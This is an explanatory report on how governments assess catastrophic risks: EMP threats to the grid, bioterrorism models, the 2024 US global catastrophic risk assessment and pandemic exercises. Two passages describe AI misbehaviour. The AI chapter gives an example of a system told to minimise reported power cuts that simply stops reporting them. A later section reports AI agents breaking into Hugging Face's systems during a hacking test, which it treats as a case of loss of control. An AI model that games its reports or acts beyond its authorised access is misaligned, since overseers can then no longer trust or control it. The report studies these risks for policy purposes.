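Within months, the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, academic and industry specialists, criticized the study in OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019). Its members noted that utilities fund EPRI. They were not neutral themselves, since they wanted the government to rely on the EMP Commission's reports instead. The table gives the main differences, with the relay voltages as the task force reported them.

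| | EMP Commission | EPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All critical infrastructure | Electricity transmission |
| Surge at which relays failed in tests | 3–5 kilovolts | 15–80 kilovolts |
| Peak late pulse | 85 volts per kilometre | About 35 volts per kilometre |
| Expected blackout | Widespread, perhaps for a year or more | Regional |

The difference in the relay results seems to come from the data, and more tests could resolve it. The critics complained that EPRI had not named the makes and models it tested, so nobody could tell whether the two teams had tested similar equipment. Modeling better explains the difference in the late pulse, since EPRI used a Los Alamos calculation while the commission worked from the Soviet tests.

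The critics also argued that EPRI's assumed attack, a single weapon exploding 200 kilometres up, was too mild, because an enemy might use several weapons and an explosion at 75 kilometres would produce a much stronger early pulse. The point about several weapons is a good one, but the point about height is weaker. The early pulse reaches only places within sight of the explosion. By simple geometry, that area is about 3 million square kilometres for an explosion at 75 kilometres, compared with nearly 8 million at 200. The late pulse, by the critics' own account, is strongest from an explosion at about 150 kilometres, so one weapon cannot produce both pulses at their strongest.

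EPRI's stronger case also partly answers the objection. According to Defense Department figures that the Congressional Research Service reproduces, even a one-megaton weapon detonated at the most effective height produces a peak of 57 kilovolts per metre, not far above the 50 that EPRI tried. A weapon a hundredth as powerful still produces 18, so a country would not need an advanced arsenal to do some damage.

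The most important disagreement is about what happens after the relays fail. The critics pointed out that the blackout of 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, began with overgrown trees touching power lines. They doubted that relay failures at thousands of points at once would cause a smaller blackout. EPRI acknowledged that it needed more research on how damaged relays would affect the grid's stability.

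The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. By 2017 the commission itself regarded modern relays as comparatively robust and considered remote control systems the weakest part of the grid. EPRI largely left those systems out, so its result is good evidence about relays and transformers in the transmission system but poor evidence about whether the power would stay on.

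### What later work has settled

Government laboratories have since tested more equipment. The Congressional Research Service lists the results, and they support each side on different points.

Sandia, another nuclear weapons laboratory, injected simulated early pulses into three kinds of substation circuit in 2020. It found no damage or unwanted operation below 180 kilovolts, well above what it expected a real pulse to produce in such cables. This supports EPRI's view that substations are fairly tough. At Oak Ridge, a Department of Energy laboratory, Tarditi, Besnoff and colleagues (2019) called the late pulse a "reduced risk event" in *High-Voltage Modeling and Testing of Transformer, Line Interface Devices*, but they also found that early surges might get past the devices that protect transformers.

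Power stations did worse in tests. In 2020, tests for the Electric Infrastructure Security Council, a non-governmental body, exposed a working station to simulated pulses, and the fields penetrated it easily. Unprotected relays and control systems also failed, which fits the commission's findings better than Sandia's. *Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020) describes work on the same two kinds of equipment by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's centre for research on nuclear effects, and its contractors.

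Nobody has settled how a whole grid would behave. In 2021, Sandia tried to model the early and late pulses together on an invented grid, but left out harmonics, the distortions of the current that can trip or damage equipment. Its researchers said they needed to do significantly more work before they could draw realistic conclusions.

In January 2021 the Department of Energy published standard pulses for testing. It chose 50 kilovolts per metre for the early pulse, as in EPRI's stronger case, and up to 80 volts per kilometre for the late one, close to the commission's figure. It added that these levels might be twice the threat as it then assessed it. Half the late-pulse maximum is 40 volts per kilometre, not far from EPRI's figure. The department had in effect adopted the commission's number as a safety margin without endorsing it as a prediction. This is a sensible way to use a disputed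 model, because a relay that passes the harder test will also pass the easier one.

### Attackers who choose

More tests cannot remove doubt about an enemy's decisions. DHS faced this problem in its recurring assessment of bioterrorism, which began after a 2004 presidential directive. The first edition, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk using a computer model built as a long event tree. The model assigned probabilities both to chance events, such as whether police would discover the plot, and to the terrorists' own decisions, such as which agent to use and where to release it.

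The National Research Council reviewed the model in its 2008 report *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. Its main objection was that terrorists do not choose attacks at random. They can study the country's defences and pick the attack that best serves their aims, so the probability of each attack changes whenever the government acts.

Suppose attack A would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, attack B would kill 800, and each would succeed half the time. Analysts think there is a 60% chance that terrorists will choose A over B, so the expected deaths are 460. The government then builds a defence that cuts A's chance of success to 10%. If the analysts keep the 60% estimate, expected deaths fall to 220 and the defence appears to have halved the risk. But terrorists who notice the defence will switch to B, and expected deaths will be 400.

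The reviewers also found that the model contained mathematical mistakes and far more detail than the data could support. They advised the department not to use it in its existing form and to adopt methods that treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

DHS kept the event tree and continued to issue assessments every two years. The fullest public defence of the method was *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), by Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, one of whom worked for the department. They argued that no single method was likely to be enough and that event trees still had a place beside the alternatives. Their argument is fair but incomplete. Models of a calculating enemy require analysts to know what the enemy wants, and analysts may not know. An event tree can give a reasonable picture of the risk today if intelligence analysts supply the probabilities. But it becomes misleading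 when officials use it to choose defences, unless the analysts re-estimate the terrorists' choices for each defence under consideration.

### Planning for shared consequences

Planners can avoid some of these arguments by preparing for a disaster's effects rather than its cause. Large transformers are the standard example. They are custom-built and hard to move, and the National Academies found that a new one can take months or years to deliver. A stock of spares would help after an EMP attack, a solar storm or a bombing, so planners can justify it without deciding which of these is most likely. DHS and EPRI spent six years developing a "recovery transformer", a spare designed for fast transport and installation. HSToday reports that DHS presented a programme of emergency spares as a key preparation for any rare, severe event.

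The number of spare transformers to buy still depends on the disaster. Ten might be enough after a bombing but far too few after the worst EMP attack. Shared planning also misses damage specific to one hazard. For example, spare transformers are no use if the relays have burnt out, and spare relays are little use in a pandemic that keeps the engineers at home.

### Choosing for every plausible model

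Assessors can also keep all the plausible models and look for a measure that does tolerably well under each. Suppose an official can afford only one of two protections against EMP, either devices that block the late pulse's currents from transformers or a mixed package of shielded cables, spare relays and a few spare transformers. The table shows invented losses from an attack, in billions of dollars, under three models of the damage.

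| Measure | Little damage | Control electronics fail | Transformers burn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking devices | 12 | 100 | 40 |
| Mixed package | 14 | 50 | 60 |

The blocking devices do better under two of the three models. If the electronics fail, however, an official who bought the devices loses $50 billion more than necessary. With the mixed package, the loss exceeds that of the better choice by at most $20 billion. Analysts call this difference regret. An official who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should buy the mixed package, and can decide this without estimating probabilities.

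If the official assigns probabilities to the models, the better option depends on which expert supplies them. An expert who gives the models chances of 10%, 20% and 70%, in the order of the table, expects losses of $49.2 billion with the blocking devices and $53.4 billion with the mixed package, and prefers the devices. An expert who gives them 30%, 40% and 30% expects losses of $55.6 billion and $42.2 billion, and prefers the package. Under deep uncertainty there is no agreed way to choose between these two experts.

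Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND did much to develop, applies this idea on a larger scale. Analysts run a plan through thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the ones in which it fails badly and revise the plan. The answer still depends on which models they include. Suppose they add a fourth model, in which burnt-out transformers take years to replace and losses are $100 billion with the blocking devices and $300 billion with the package. The largest regret from the package is now $200 billion, and the blocking devices become the safer choice. An advocate may therefore win the argument by getting one frightening model onto the list, so somebody independent should decide which models are plausible.

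### The House of Lords and the British method

In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee made a broader version of this criticism of the British government. It argued that the national assessment was badly suited to rare, severe events because it relied on likelihood scores that nobody could estimate well for such events, looked only two years ahead and treated each risk largely in isolation. The committee wanted officials to pay more attention to vulnerability, meaning the ways the country could fail whatever the cause. It also thought the government was too secretive, which made it hard for outsiders to challenge the assessment.

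Vulnerability is a good place to start when likelihood estimates are unreliable. Officials can find out how long hospitals would last without mains power, and the answer helps them prepare for many kinds of disaster. But they cannot fix every weakness at once, so they still need a rough idea of likelihood to set priorities.

In its reply in March 2022, the government accepted that the method could be improved and pointed to a review already in progress, on which the Royal Academy of Engineering was advising. It did not agree to set up the independent office that the committee had proposed. Later editions of the register cover hazards over the next five years, which partly meets the complaint about its time horizon. The academy advised officials to consider several scenarios for each risk, and the Cabinet Office now plans to make changes of that kind from 2027, about six years after the committee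 reported.

### Action, more study or delay

Uncertainty about the effects of an electromagnetic pulse (EMP) has mostly led the American government to commission more research. The Congressional Research Service treats this uncertainty as a cause of the dispute over protecting infrastructure. Many in the electricity industry do not want to pay for unproven equipment based on limited research, while some policymakers and campaigners think engineers already know enough to begin widespread protection. No federal rule requires power companies to protect their equipment against a nuclear EMP. When GAO asked electricity suppliers about their work on EMP, only three of the eleven that replied had studied how a pulse might affect their networks.

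The infrastructure law of 2021 shows the same preference. Congress authorised $50 million over five years for a programme to model risks to energy networks, and named EMP as one of them. The same law authorised $5 billion in grants to protect the grid physically, but only against the more familiar hazards of extreme weather, wildfire and natural disasters.

Some of the delay is reasonable. GAO reported industry concerns that some protective devices could make the grid less reliable. A utility that installs thousands of blocking devices before anyone has tried them on a working grid might cause the blackouts it hopes to prevent. Trials are worth waiting for when a measure is expensive or risky and the results could change the decision.

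That argument doesn't apply to the cheaper measures. EPRI, the EMP Commission and the Electric Infrastructure Security Council all found that relatively simple steps, such as shielding and grounding cables, greatly reduce the damage from the early pulse. EPRI concluded that substation electronics need more protection, and it began trials at more than a dozen substations. For the late pulse, *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies* (Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2022) proposes steps that operators could build into the software they already use to run the grid. A utility can take these precautions without knowing whether the EMP Commission or EPRI is right about the size of the blackout.

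## What did the first US assessment of global catastrophic risk find?

The first US assessment concluded that the risk of a global catastrophe has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next ten years, mainly because of human activity. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) quantified the risk of volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. They also reported estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%, and called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain. They do not seem to have produced the estimate of total risk over 30 years that Congress required.

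### Who wrote it and for whom

To comply with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, DHS's science directorate and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center to assess the risks. RAND runs the centre for DHS as a federally funded research and development centre, which works for a government department without being part of it. Nineteen authors wrote the report, which RAND presented to the public in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (31 October 2024), ten months after the statutory deadline.

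The assessment includes a disclaimer that its results do not necessarily reflect the official opinion or policy of DHS. This protects the authors' independence, but it also means the department could send Congress the findings without committing itself to any of them.

### How the authors assessed each risk

The report covers six threats and hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. For each, the authors searched research databases by keyword and summarised what they found. They used only unclassified and non-sensitive work, which matters little for volcanoes but excludes secret intelligence on nuclear forces and biological weapons.

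They looked at four kinds of consequence:

- deaths, to the nearest order of magnitude;
- damage to ecosystems;
- instability in the economy and government;
- "reduced human capability", which means a loss of health, relationships or control over one's surroundings.

The assessment does not judge a catastrophe by its death toll alone, since an event could kill few people and still bring normal life to a halt. The fourth category is vague, as the assessment acknowledges, but it is useful for assessing AI risk. If AI systems took over important decisions from humans without killing anyone, a death count would capture none of the harm.

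The assessment also describes how good the evidence is for each hazard and, where possible, rates confidence in the estimated effects. Low confidence means that an estimate could easily change, not that the hazard is improbable. For instance, the assessment estimates that the climate effects of a supervolcanic eruption could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, mostly by destroying the food supply. It rates confidence in this range as low because few peer-reviewed studies support it.

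The assessment does not rate the likelihood of the six risks on a common scale. It gives average waiting times for eruptions and impacts, percentages for global warming, a range of other people's estimates for nuclear war, and words for AI. Its reasons are that the evidence for many of the probabilities is too thin to trust, and that the risks arise in such different ways that comparing them by number would "submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead it describes the steps by which each catastrophe could happen, which shows where somebody could intervene. This is a reasonable way to find protective measures, but it is less help to an official who has to divide a budget among the six.

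### The findings

| Threat or hazard | Likelihood | Scale | Next ten years | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, no figure | Could worsen other catastrophes, destabilise society or disempower people | Probably rising, by an unknown amount | How people will build and use AI |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 30 m across: once a century; 300 m: once in 100,000 years; 3 km: once in 10 million years | A city, a country or the whole world, depending on size | Steady or falling | Undiscovered objects, especially comets |
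| Climate change | Over 2°C this century: above 90%; over 4°C: below 1% | Regional catastrophe at 2°C, possibly wider at 4°C | Rising | Tipping points, and failures that set off others |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, perhaps billions of indirect ones | Rising | Leaders' decisions and indirect effects |
| Pandemic | No single figure | Mass death and illness, with economic and social disruption | Rising | Laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
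| Supervolcano | Once in about 15,000 years | Up to billions of deaths | Steady | Where and when, and the effect on climate |

The supervolcano figure has changed greatly as researchers have learned to correct for an incomplete record. A supereruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, and the last one was in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago. Some earlier estimates from rock deposits put the average time between supereruptions as high as 714,000 years. Geologists then allowed for deposits that had eroded away or not been found, and the most recent rock-based estimate is 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000. A separate study counted layers of volcanic sulphur in the ice of Greenland and Antarctica and estimated 14,300 years. The agreement between two different kinds of record is good reason to take the figure seriously.

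By these estimates, a supereruption is more than 600 times as likely in any year as a three-kilometre asteroid impact. Space agencies can search for asteroids and may be able to deflect one, but Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent an eruption. Governments can only watch for warning signs, move people and store food. Officials evacuated about 85,000 people before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, saving an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 lives. But a supereruption would be at least a hundred times as large, and evacuation would not prevent the crop failures that followed.

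The assessment cites a yearly chance of about 1% for an influenza pandemic that kills at least 8 in every 10,000 people, or nearly six million worldwide, and below 0.02% for one as deadly as the 1918 pandemic. It predicts that pandemics like COVID-19 will become two to four times as frequent as people travel more and push further into wild habitats. It also predicts that natural outbreaks will remain the greatest danger for the next decade, although the risk from engineered pathogens is growing. The evidence is strong for the trend in natural outbreaks, but there is little for the other kinds.

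The nuclear chapter contains the widest disagreement. Martin Hellman, a mathematician, puts the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year, which comes to about 54% by 2100. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was 8% among experts and 4% among superforecasters. These figures conflict less than they appear to, because the tournament counted only events that killed at least a tenth of humanity, and a large nuclear war might not kill that many.

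The authors are much more confident that a nuclear war would not cause human extinction. They imagine fifty 15-kiloton weapons hitting each city of at least ten million people. Even on the worst assumptions, the fires would send less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, while the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs put up between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that today's weapons could destroy civilisation without killing everyone. The authors accept that somebody could in principle build an arsenal designed to do so.

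### The AI chapter

Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop were responsible for the report's work on AI, which it defines as computer systems that perform tasks such as reasoning, decision-making and learning at or near human level. Concern about these systems comes from their growing abilities, the influence people give them and the competition that drives companies to release them quickly.

The chapter sets out five ways in which AI could make a catastrophe more likely, as the headings used by Willis and colleagues show:

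- **Dangerous information.** A system could tell a malicious person how to do something harmful.
- **Specification failure.** A system does what its designers asked, but they asked for the wrong thing. An invented example is a program told to minimise reported power cuts that stops reporting them.
- **Robustness failure.** A system that worked well in testing breaks down in conditions it has not met before.
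- **Adversarial attack.** Somebody feeds a system misleading inputs to make it go wrong.
- **Hidden errors.** People may find it hard to notice a system's mistakes, or to correct them.

These problems could lead to harm in five areas. Three are catastrophes that could happen without AI: nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage. The nuclear chapter, for example, cites researchers who argue that AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers and make war more likely. The fourth area is disruption of society, government, the economy and critical infrastructure. The fifth is global human disempowerment, in which people lose control over their own future. This could happen if a machine rebelled, but also if people handed over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back.

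This structure is the most useful part of the chapter for a government, because most of the harms fall to existing departments. A health department can study how AI changes the risk of a pandemic without first deciding whether machines will ever outthink people. But no department normally works on disempowerment.

The authors expect the risk to grow over the next decade but cannot say with any confidence by how much. They also warn that the harm may not arrive as a single event. Unlike an asteroid strike, the steady spread of AI through critical infrastructure could do damage over many years. An emergency agency that waits for a disaster before it responds could miss this kind of danger.

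The authors did not put a number on AI risk. The technology is new and has not yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, and there is little rigorous modelling to use instead. The risk also depends on people's decisions about safety and use. The authors doubt that even a structured expert elicitation would help, because they would have low confidence in estimates from any source for the foreseeable future.

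The last argument is weaker than the others. Nuclear war also depends on human decisions, and no two nuclear powers have ever fought one, yet the nuclear chapter has a table of thirteen estimates. The AI chapter has no such table, although participants in the same tournament were also asked about AI. A similar table, with the same warnings, would have shown Congress how much informed people disagreed.

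Willis and colleagues also take up the objection that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harm that AI already does. They quote an editorial in the journal *Nature* that compares such talk to a magician's sleight of hand. Their answer is to look for policies that people on both sides could support because they guard against present and future harm together. Several of the AI measures in the report fit that description:

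| Aim | Measures listed for AI |
|---|---|
| Make a catastrophe less likely | Build safe, secure and trustworthy systems; pause development until safety protocols exist |
| Interrupt the path to harm | Assess the risk of each use; keep people in charge of high-risk decisions; monitor systems after release; keep the ability to change them or roll them back |
| Respond and recover | "Not applicable", because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain |

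The assessment presents these as options and does not recommend a pause. It notes elsewhere that any judgement about AI should weigh its benefits against its risks.

The last row is hard to defend. Response and recovery are FEMA's main work, and FEMA helped commission the report. The authors believe AI could disrupt critical infrastructure. After such a disruption, people would need water, food and power whatever the cause, and FEMA could plan for that now. There may be nothing useful to plan for after complete human disempowerment, but that is only one of the five areas.

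The report's general recommendations leave the same question open. The report advises governments to plan where adequate evidence supports the assessment, to fund research where it does not, and to adapt their planning to uncertainty that research cannot remove. AI could fall under either of the last two recommendations. Officials would put off planning for it if they expected research to resolve the uncertainty, but would start now if they thought the uncertainty was permanent.

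### Did the report meet the Act's requirements?

Willis and colleagues do not list the estimate of total risk over 30 years among the tasks they took on from the Act in their introduction, and their summary gives no total. They had some of the figures needed for one, because several that they report convert easily to a 30-year chance if the yearly chance stays the same.

| Event | Figure in the report | Chance over 30 years |
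|---|---|---|
| Large-scale nuclear war (Hellman) | About 1% a year | 26% |
| Influenza as deadly as in 1918 | Below 0.02% a year | Below 0.6% |
| Supereruption | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Impact of a 3 km asteroid | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| AI catastrophe | None | Unknown |

The total depends almost entirely on the least reliable figures. With Hellman's estimate, it is above 26% even without AI. With the superforecasters' estimate of 0.83% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050, the same events total less than 2%. The authors had good reason to distrust any single number, but Congress had asked for an estimate along with its uncertainties. Giving this wide range, with the reasons for it, would have come closer to what the law required than giving no total. It would also have shown that research on volcanoes and asteroids can hardly change the total.

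The report better meets the demand to treat likelihood and consequences separately, which it does for each hazard. It also explains what limits each assessment and what research might help. For supervolcanoes, for example, the authors suggest studying past eruptions further and improving models of how ash and gas would affect the climate. The ten-year forecasts are mostly in words, although Congress asked for numbers as well.

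The Act also requires a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely. The authors looked for unlikely scenarios within their six subjects but did not list threats outside them. They narrowed the Act's broad category of emerging technologies to AI and synthetic biology. They acknowledge that other catastrophic risks exist or could emerge at any time, and recommend continued scanning for new ones. The report uses a severe solar storm as a worked example of how to manage a risk, with measures such as stockpiling transformers, but does not assess how likely one is or how much harm it would do.

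### How critics received it

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist who writes about climate policy, reviewed the report two weeks after it appeared. In *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), he called it well done and an excellent starting point. His main criticisms are of the law more than the authors. He would update the assessment every year or two instead of every ten years and add several subjects. An earlier paper of his listed a massive solar storm among the extraordinary hazards for which the world is wholly unprepared. A reader who commented on the review was also disappointed that Congress had left solar storms out.

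Pielke was most interested in the report's climate chapter, and welcomed the authors' refusal to call climate change an existential risk. He is right that they found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill a quarter of humanity, but his summary is firmer than theirs. They rate the chance that the warming now projected for this century threatens civilisation as low but not zero, and they warn that studies of one effect at a time may miss disasters that set off others.

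He also praised the choice of an independent research centre, and contrasted it with the US National Climate Assessment, which he thought political appointees and activist groups had heavily influenced. The contrast is fair on authorship, but government officials chose the six subjects the centre would study, and the authors thank several officials for advice.

### What has gone out of date

The AI findings have become outdated faster than the rest. In the pandemic chapter, Willis and colleagues cite a 2023 RAND study in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gave poor advice on which pathogen to choose, where to get it and how to turn it into a weapon. That result is no longer a safe guide. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the AI company Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat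 actors", though it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Willis and colleagues also point out that a person with good advice from AI still needs practical skill to make a weapon, and that point has held up better.

The statement that little empirical evidence exists on AI risk also needs revision. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI concluded in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that the agents were probably its own. Assessors can now study a real case of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside the control of the people who built and run them. The break-in is direct evidence about how such systems behave and how quickly their operators notice, though only weak evidence about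 the chance of a global catastrophe.

The next assessment is due in December 2033. Unless DHS updates its work sooner, Congress will have to rely on a 2024 account of AI until then.

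## Do briefings and exercises change what governments do?

Briefings and exercises often identify a country's weaknesses, but governments leave many of them unfixed. Before COVID-19, officials in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had worked through hypothetical pandemics and warned of shortages that later occurred. By its own count, the British government had fully addressed only eight of the 22 lessons from its main pandemic exercise. Recommendations were more likely to lead to change when someone had the responsibility and money to carry them out, but there are too few cases to prove that this caused the change.

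### Briefings, tabletops and full-scale exercises

Briefings mostly tell ministers or legislators what officials have already concluded. A good question may expose a gap, but a briefing cannot test whether a plan would work.

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage a disaster talk through an invented one. An organiser announces each new development, and the participants explain what they would do. These exercises are cheap and usually take a day or two. They are a good way to find out that two agencies both think they are in charge, or that nobody thinks a task is theirs. But they don't test whether participants can do what they say they would, such as get masks to every hospital by Friday.

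In a full-scale exercise, crews drive the vehicles, set up the equipment and treat volunteers who play the casualties. The organisers may learn that a delivery takes three days instead of one. These exercises cost far more, so organisers can usually run them only in a few places and for a short time.

In a functional exercise, staff work at their usual posts in real operations centres, but nobody moves patients or supplies. The American pandemic exercise Crimson Contagion ended with one in August 2019, after two tabletop exercises and a seminar. *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists more than 35 operations centres that took part. It also records that HHS and FEMA kept their information in different software, which made it hard to maintain one national picture of the outbreak. Officials in a tabletop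 exercise would probably have missed this problem because they would not have had to use the software.

After an exercise, the organisers write an after-action report. American agencies have no standard method for writing these reports, according to a paper published by the National Academies, and concerns about liability and politics can make the writers less frank.

### Germany's 2012 scenario

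Germany provides an example of a briefing without an exercise. The interior ministry's annual risk analysis for 2012, which members of the Bundestag received in January 2013, described a pandemic caused by a fictional coronavirus called Modi-SARS. The Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, led the development of the scenario.

In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people in Asia, and travellers bring it to Germany before anyone recognises it. Three waves follow over three years, until a vaccine becomes available. About six million people are ill at the peak of the first wave, and at least 7.5 million die in all. The analysts expected such an event once in 100 to 1,000 years.

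This imagined disease was much deadlier than COVID-19, but the analysts foresaw several of the pandemic's practical problems. They expected far more patients than hospitals could treat. They also warned that protective equipment, disinfectant and medicines would run short, because everyone would order them at once and manufacturers could not keep up.

The analysis was meant to inform planners and did not assign named officials measures to complete by a deadline. Responsibility was also divided between the federal government and the states. Together they revised the national pandemic plan in 2016 and 2017, but it was for influenza. Germany had no national reserve of protective equipment when COVID-19 arrived, and the federal cabinet did not decide to create one until June 2020.

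Reformers elsewhere often ask for a public report and a legal duty to send it to parliament. Germany had both, but the masks were still not bought.

### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Britain held two important exercises in 2016. Hallett (2024), the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the fullest account of both in *Module 1 report*.

In February, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. In the scenario, three patients arrived at hospital with symptoms, and the outbreak grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked how South Korea had handled a real outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary self-isolation.

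The health department was supposed to assign these actions to particular people but did not. Its most senior official told the Inquiry that some of the actions had been partly pursued. Nobody finished the South Korean paper or the work on quarantine. In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a better understanding of Asian countries' responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier.

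Exercise Cygnus was much larger. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from central government, the devolved nations, the health service, eight local resilience forums and six prisons practised responding to an influenza pandemic. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths.

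Participants found that the health service, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would need a great deal of help to take them. Officials also relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the written plans. The exercise report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

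Much of this never reached the government's work plan. A ministerial subcommittee discussed pandemic flu in February 2017, but Hallett found no reference at the meeting to the report's central conclusion. The ministers did agree to look at keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic and using more radical ways to slow transmission. They set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, run jointly by the Cabinet Office and the health department, but its work plan omitted all three ideas.

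The board was also short of staff. In August 2017 the head of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat warned the national security adviser that the health department had not committed enough people. The board later lost more staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal.

A government review released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) found that officials had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons, partly addressed six, and were still working on the other eight. This count is only a rough measure of progress, because it weights a new guidance document the same as thousands of hospital beds and because the government was assessing its own work.

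Some of the work proved useful. The board's plan included a draft law for a flu pandemic, which UK Government (2026), a paper on carrying out the new pandemic strategy, describes as the initial framework for the Coronavirus Act 2020. The draft lacked some of the powers ministers needed, but it gave them a starting point in an emergency. Drafting the bill was also a well-defined task that lawyers could finish without buying equipment or hiring nurses.

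The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020. *Lloyd*, a news story by Peters in the local government magazine *The MJ*, reports evidence to the Inquiry that ministers and officials in London had kept the lessons from local government. Eight local forums had taken part in the exercise, but councils elsewhere could not correct their plans using findings they had not seen.

### Crimson Contagion

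The American exercise had a similar subject. In its scenario, tourists caught a new influenza virus in China and carried it home, and doctors in Chicago were the first in the United States to detect it. The scenario's forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital treatment and 586,000 to die. Nineteen federal departments and agencies, twelve states and 87 hospitals took part in the four-day functional exercise.

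HHS was supposed to lead the response but could not give other departments orders and lacked the money to pay them for their help. It expected to need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous strain appeared. Participants were unsure whether the President could use the main disaster relief law, the Stafford Act, for a disease. The country also lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough masks, needles, vaccines and medicines, and could not count on imports because other countries would want the same supplies.

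The after-action report recommended clear written procedures for emergencies outside the Stafford Act. It also advised the government to decide in advance who would get scarce supplies and to consider increasing domestic production.

HHS dated the report January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. Congress provided the first emergency money, about $8 billion, more than six weeks after that case. A week later, on 13 March, the President declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, and FEMA soon took over coordination from HHS. Officials had correctly predicted a legal problem, a funding delay and a shortage.

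The *New York Times*, as summarised by HuffPost, reported that the administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. The administration pointed to a September 2019 executive order on influenza vaccines. The criticism is only partly fair. No government could have built mask factories in the five months between the exercise and the first cases, but the administration could have settled which department was in charge. HHS traced the need for the exercise to problems in its responses to swine flu, Ebola and Zika, so some of the weaknesses were years old.

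The report carried instructions to share it only with those who needed to know and to keep it in a locked container. It became public in September 2020, after a freedom of information request.

The Cygnus and Crimson Contagion exercises were both flawed because their scenarios started too late to stop the disease early. Cygnus began in week seven of the pandemic and Crimson Contagion 47 days after the first American case, so participants practised coping with mass illness instead of preventing it. Exercise Alice covered the early stage, when testing and quarantine might still have contained the outbreak, but nobody took on the actions it recommended.

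### What the Covid-19 Inquiry concluded

In her report on the first part of the Inquiry, which covered resilience and preparedness, Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had not learned enough from exercises and earlier outbreaks. The only pandemic strategy, a 2011 plan for influenza, was virtually abandoned when COVID-19 arrived.

Her central criticism is that officials using the risk assessment took the worst-case death toll as a given and planned to manage the casualties, without also asking how to prevent them. This helps explain why Britain had plans for storing bodies but no testing system that could expand quickly. She wanted officials to assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, including ones in which early action succeeds.

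The criticism that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic is stronger for testing and quarantine than for hospitals. Influenza spreads so fast that planners had some reason to doubt they could contain it, but they wrongly applied that doubt to other diseases. A shortage of hospital beds and protective equipment, however, is a problem in a flu or a coronavirus pandemic. If the government had acted on all the Cygnus lessons about capacity, Britain would have been better prepared for COVID-19, even with a plan designed for flu.

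According to Civil Service World, the Inquiry concluded that turnover among ministers and officials erased the institutional memory of past exercises. Cygnus had already shown that people were relying on memory instead of written plans, which is dangerous when staff leave often.

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She said governments should publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months and an action plan within six, naming the body responsible for each step. She also called for outside "red teams" to challenge plans regularly and for an independent statutory body to examine the country's preparedness.

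### The government's response and Exercise Pegasus

In January 2025 the UK government accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. In an update that July, it promised a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, though not always on a pandemic. If officials sharply raise their estimate of a risk's impact, that risk becomes a priority for an exercise. This usefully ties the exercises to the risk assessment, which the American laws do only loosely.

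The government rejected the statutory body and chose expert panels instead. It agreed to publish lessons from its largest exercises unless there was a good reason not to, such as national security, but said publication could take up to twelve months. After a year, some of the people who need to act on the findings will have changed jobs. The government could publish the main findings quickly and add the detail later, since a long report takes time to check.

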